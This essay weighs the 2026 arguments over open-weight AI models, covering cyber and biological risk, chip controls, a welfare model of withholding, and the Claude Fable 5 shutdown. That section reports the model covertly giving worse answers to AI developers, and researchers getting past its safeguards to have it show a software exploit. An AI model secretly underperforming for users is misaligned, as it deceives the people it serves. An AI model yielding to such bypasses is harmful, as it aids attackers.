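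The most public test came in October 2026, when a series of critical flaws in popular software, including PHP2Shell, became known. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, looked back on the month soon afterwards in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He wrote that developers were building fixes, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were strained. He thought the chaos had so far affected only those who run large digital products, but warned that this could change.

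This roughly fits Ng's argument, though it is less reassuring than he implies. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached that level, and little seemed to have changed. After October, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it.

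Attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to the company, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. But defenders found these flaws first, so the count is weak evidence about the flaws that attackers find themselves.

The security practitioner Joshua Saxe doubts that giving attackers more flaws to exploit leads to many more break-ins. He argued in June, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, that attackers could already get into most networks when they chose to, so extra flaws help them little. He also argued that defenders are short of labour, and that AI might eventually give them a hundred agents for every human engineer. He saw no surge in successful attacks at the time and promised to reconsider if the evidence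 changed.

### The weakest targets

Average security can improve a great deal without protecting everyone. If AI enabled 99% of 10,000 organisations to repel an attack, a hundred would still be open to it, and attackers would look for those. Examples include Ng's regional bank and a hospital with software that nobody updates. Government help would be useful to both, but open weights by themselves do little for an organisation that has nobody to run the model.

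Zhang argues that, in general, an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to cover every way in. He also cites a poll of experts by Potter and colleagues (2025), which suggests that the balance may favour offence, at least in the short term. The poll records opinions, and it predates the models of 2026.

The critics have a stronger case on the size of the harm, because defenders in cybersecurity usually get another chance. An attack that shuts down a bank or a hospital can ruin lives, but staff can rebuild the computers, as Hugging Face's did, and others can learn from the attack and fix the same vulnerability. The proliferation argument depends on a single successful attack being catastrophic. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor PHP2Shell came close to that, though a simultaneous attack on many power grids might be catastrophic.

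### Biological weapons

Defenders with AI may not be able to stop a pandemic. Ng thinks AI adds little to this danger because carrying out an attack is harder than getting good advice about it. Anyone can ask ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal (find a good coach, pick the right sport, train hard), but winning one is still very hard. Making and spreading a bioweapon likewise takes laboratory work, experiments and many separate steps. Most of the biologists he consulted seemed to think it would be hard even with AI.

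Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. Written tests had been more alarming. Zhang describes an August 2025 test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, where the best models, some of them open-weight, came within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts. The laboratory result is better evidence of what a novice can do, and it supports Ng.

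The trial doesn't settle the question, though, because a trial of that size can miss a modest benefit and the models are now well over a year old. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with a few years of laboratory training already has the manual skills and may lack only the advice that AI supplies. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

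Ng also proposed an early warning sign. He reasoned that before AI lets a small terrorist group create dangerous organisms, it will probably let rich drug companies create many cures quickly and cheaply, and the world will notice. People can check this prediction, but the sign could come too late, because drug companies need years of trials to show that a cure is safe and works, while terrorists don't need trials. A better sign would be how fast companies get from an idea to a molecule that works in the laboratory.

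Dario Amodei raised a similar asymmetry in July 2026, in a reply to the open letter that Anthropic published. He doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that capable models may be able to weaponize a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. He cites the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. He presents this as a worry that testing before release should settle, and doesn't claim to have shown it. Amodei's company sells closed models, so he has a financial interest in the debate, as a16z does.

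The history of those vaccines suggests he is right about defence. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it in December. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only those few days. Trials, manufacturing and vaccination took nearly all the remaining time, and AI can speed those up far less. Attackers also have slow physical work to do, as Ng points out, but they have to finish it only once, in one laboratory, while defenders have to reach billions of people.

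Andreessen's case for biological defence is therefore strongest for measures put in place before an attack. Synthetic DNA companies can check orders for dangerous sequences, hospitals can watch for unfamiliar infections, and building owners can install filters that remove viruses from the air. AI could improve the screening and monitoring. The filters would work even against a new virus, but someone would still have to pay for them years in advance, even with wider access to AI models.

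## The claim that restriction would fail or concentrate power

Delaying the spread of dangerous models would be valuable because defences against them take years to put in place, but Marc Andreessen thinks governments can't do it. In his 2023 essay for a16z, he contrasts AI with plutonium, calling AI "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code", and says anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers. He argues that to stop it spreading, a world government would have to monitor every computer and seize rogue chips, and "we would not have a society left to protect".

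Bostrom's imagined bomb is so dangerous because, unlike a plutonium bomb, it needs no rare material. If AI is as easy to get as Andreessen says, the danger is therefore greater. His point counts against restriction, the remedy in the proliferation argument, but not against the steps that lead up to it.

### Chips as a limit on spread

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restriction would fail for technical reasons. He pointed out that employees can leak a model's weights and thieves can copy them. He also thought governments couldn't enforce limits on computing power, because gamers owned more of it than AI companies did and could pool their machines over the internet to train a model, as volunteers had done for scientific projects.

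Copying is as easy as Howard says, but the strongest open-weight models still come from companies with a lot of chips. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. Lambert had guessed in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that a model on the scale of Claude Mythos would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips to run, at roughly $10,000 a day. He concluded that publishing one wouldn't be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

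This lowers the number of holders, though perhaps not among the people who matter most. A week at Lambert's price costs $70,000, which is trivial for a state and affordable for a successful criminal gang. Many attackers wouldn't need a whole cluster either, because a hosting company can run one copy of an open model for thousands of customers. Commey cites estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute that a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. A hosting company can at least notice an attack and cut the customer off, and governments could require that without monitoring home computers.

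Amodei would intervene earlier, when companies sell the chips. In the reply Anthropic published to the open-weights letter, he argues that China makes too few advanced chips to surpass American models without American hardware. He wants the US to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling. He mainly fears an authoritarian state having the strongest AI, but he adds that chip controls would also make it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law.

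Kimi K3 challenges the case for chip controls. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that it approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. That doesn't prove chip controls fail, because the US has never applied them tightly. Amodei himself calls chip smuggling rampant, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing sales of H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

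Distillation is another way round the controls. A developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which takes much less computing than training one from scratch. The US government has accused Chinese companies of doing this covertly and on an industrial scale, and has threatened sanctions. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* reports that Moonshot denies it. Amodei accepts that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones. So a company that keeps its weights private can still lose much of its lead by selling access to the model.

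Governments can slow the spread of the best models by controlling chips and watching a few large developers, so Andreessen is wrong to present totalitarian surveillance and free spread as the only choices. They probably can't hold a particular capability back for good, because better chips and methods keep making it cheaper to reproduce. A government that insisted on trying would have to monitor smaller and smaller buyers, which would eventually lead to the surveillance Andreessen warns about.

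### Who has to wait

A delay of some months is worth more if it holds up attackers than if it holds up defenders. Commey models this problem mathematically. A laboratory has a finished AI model that would help both sides. It can keep the model behind a controlled service, give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

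The paper divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal the weights, distil the model or find a foreign equivalent. Defenders spread across many organisations can also look for substitutes, but they often have fewer ways to get them. Opportunistic attackers can do little until somebody publishes a model.

If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a constant rate λ_S per year and defenders at a rate λ_D, so the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that someone still has no substitute after t years is

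e^(−λt).

If the AI model is equally useful to everyone, then after one year publication adds 39% of its usefulness for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders. The paper's main result is that restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. But opportunistic attackers find substitutes at a rate close to zero, so publication gives them almost the full benefit, and they are the large group that people worry about when they worry about proliferation.

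Commey weighs these effects together by assigning values to the harms and benefits and calculating a welfare score for each option, where higher is better. The table gives the scores under the paper's baseline assumptions and how often each option scored highest across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions.

| Option | Baseline score | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
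| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Withholding does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the highest quarter. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, controlled access comes out best almost as often as safeguarded open weights. The option with minimal restrictions, which is probably closest to what accelerationists want, does badly in all versions.

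In Commey's baseline example, selected defenders who get the model first have a 70% chance of protecting themselves within a year and before attackers find a substitute. In another example, with slower defenders and faster attackers, the chance is 11%, and a longer head start would hardly improve it. The small number of fixes in Anthropic's ledger suggests that slow defenders are a realistic assumption.

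Nobody has measured these rates. The paper also takes the harm from an irreversible catastrophe as an input, so someone who thinks one release could kill millions can set it high enough to favor controlled access however fast attackers find substitutes. The paper is more useful for cases like Kimi K3, where it supports judging a release by its marginal risk. Withholding a model doesn't weaken an adversary who already has an equivalent one, and it may leave defenders worse off. Whether to withhold stronger models is still an open question.

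### Baptists and bootleggers

Critics argue both that restriction would fail and that it would concentrate power. Both can be true if restriction fails against states and criminals but works against everyone else, as Howard expects. A rule that restricted nobody could hardly concentrate power.

Andreessen compares the politics of AI regulation to Prohibition in the 1920s. "Baptists" wanted to ban alcohol because they sincerely thought it was harmful, while "bootleggers" wanted the ban because they would profit from selling it illegally. He says AI has both sincere believers in catastrophe and executives who would profit from rules that keep competitors out, and that the bootleggers usually get what they want. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to stop banks from being "too big to fail", but Andreessen says the big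 banks co-opted the law and are now much larger.

Several of the banks in this example grew by taking over failing rivals in 2008, two years before the law existed, and their later growth doesn't show that the law caused it. Andreessen also concedes that it isn't enough to question people's motives without addressing the merits of their arguments.

In October 2023, Ng also accused some large companies of creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source, and called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His reply shows that not everyone who fears extinction is protecting a company, though some companies may still benefit from the fear.

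A month later, Ng wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that some people in the US wanted to slow open source for another reason, to keep it from the country's adversaries. He too would hate to see it used in unjust wars, but he thought the benefits of AI far outweighed the harms. He added that most countries would find it harder to catch up if American regulation held open source back. Casado told senators that incumbents would exploit licensing to push startups aside, and that academics, who can rarely afford to train large models, would lose their means of doing research.

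Howard's version is the most serious because it assumes that AI may become enormously powerful. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as they can't for a pen. The only way to make it safe, in his view, is to keep the model from the public and offer a narrow service instead. But people inside the company that built it would still have the full model, and they could use it to build the next one faster than outsiders could. Everyone who wants power would then try to buy or steal access, or join those who have it. A licensing board that decides who may build such models could become the most powerful group in the world.

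Like Ng, he would regulate uses instead, and he would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he added that rules on releasing models barely affect the big closed companies, because they usually sell access to their models or use them internally rather than release them.

Howard identifies a real danger, but open weights only partly address it because they don't redistribute chips. If Moonshot publishes Kimi K3, a university without 64 suitable chips has to rent them, while a company with a hundred thousand can run thousands of copies and train a successor. Open weights do let the university choose among suppliers, and nobody can take the model away from it. That limits what a single company can do to its customers, but the companies with the most computing power still have the most powerful AI.

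### The turn to China

Andreessen said in 2023 that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk of AI, and Casado gave the Senate a similar warning. By 2026 this warning had become the centre of a16z's case for open source. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write in the firm's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones. They want the US government to buy open-source AI, fund it and give researchers cheap computing.

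They also ask lawmakers to "ban the bans" and to beware of "bans in disguise", meaning rules that open developers can't obey. For example, open-source licences can't be revoked, so a law requiring developers to revoke them would in effect outlaw open source. They want governments to punish people who misuse a model rather than its developer.

The argument about competition with China is different from the one about concentrated power, and the two are hard to reconcile. Ramaswamy and Perault want American models to be the foundation that others build on because whoever supplies it can influence the world's norms. A government might have good reasons to want that influence, but they would be reasons to hold power rather than spread it. Their argument about prices is stronger. They cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over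 70% and saved customers $25 billion.

### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

The critics got a test case on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive security work and released Claude Fable 5, which had far stronger safeguards, to the public.

Anthropic's Fable 5 openly passed risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. But according to a passage in its 319-page safety document, it would also give deliberately worse answers to people doing cutting-edge AI development, without telling them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Howard objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser,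 thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologised the next day and made the limits visible, but kept them.

On 12 June, the government issued an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department.

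Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government imposed the controls because Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique over 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the following day.

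Ng saw both episodes as demonstrations of power over who may use AI. He thought Anthropic's restrictions on hacking and bioweapons were well justified, but he objected to its limits on building competing models, which he compared to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival software with its tools. He also opposed the export controls. He expected other countries and many businesses to invest more in open models as a result, because nobody could cut off their access to those models.

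The shutdown is better evidence for the claim about power than anything the critics had in 2023. Within four days, one company and one government department decided what AI hundreds of millions of people could use, and other models could match the evidence on which the department acted. But the shutdown is also evidence against the claim that restriction is impossible. A single letter was enough, and no official had to inspect anyone's computer. The letter worked because the weights were private, and a similar letter could not have recalled Kimi K2.7.

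### The open-weights letter and mandatory testing

Kimi K3 came out a month after the shutdown, and the Trump administration reportedly considered banning Chinese open models. On 24 July, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft and 24 other organisations, including a16z, signed the first version. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that it didn't mention China or Moonshot. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and in *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August.

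Besides its claims about security, the letter argues that open weights prevent AI's gains from going to only a few companies, because they create competition among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It also defends distillation as a common technique and asks governments to address unlawful uses through targeted rules.

Anthropic didn't sign, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory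 safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Nearly everyone in this debate can be accused of self-interest. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, that companies like Replit want cheap models to build on, and that OpenAI may fear government interference in its releases. a16z invests in AI and is a major funder of Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, so it could also be a bootlegger by Andreessen's own test.

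Google and OpenAI signed the letter, which is also evidence against the theory that large closed companies want to suppress open source. Forlini gives a selfish reason for them to sign, but a theory that can explain both signing and refusing is little help in judging whether open weights are safe.

Amodei's proposal is milder than the licensing that Ng and Casado attacked. A developer whose model passes testing could publish its weights, and Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. But a test matters only if failing it has consequences, and Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in law. If developers must pass a test before they can release a model, that is a form of licensing, and Howard's question about who controls the board applies.

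Such a test could also become one of a16z's "bans in disguise". A closed developer can pass by adding safeguards and monitoring, while an open developer has to show that the model is safe after users have removed its safeguards. This stricter standard is reasonable for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, because users will remove the safeguards, but it would be a needless obstacle for an ordinary model. The effect on open source therefore depends mostly on where governments set the threshold. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, with China taking part. Otherwise, Moonshot could publish an untested model, and people everywhere could download it.
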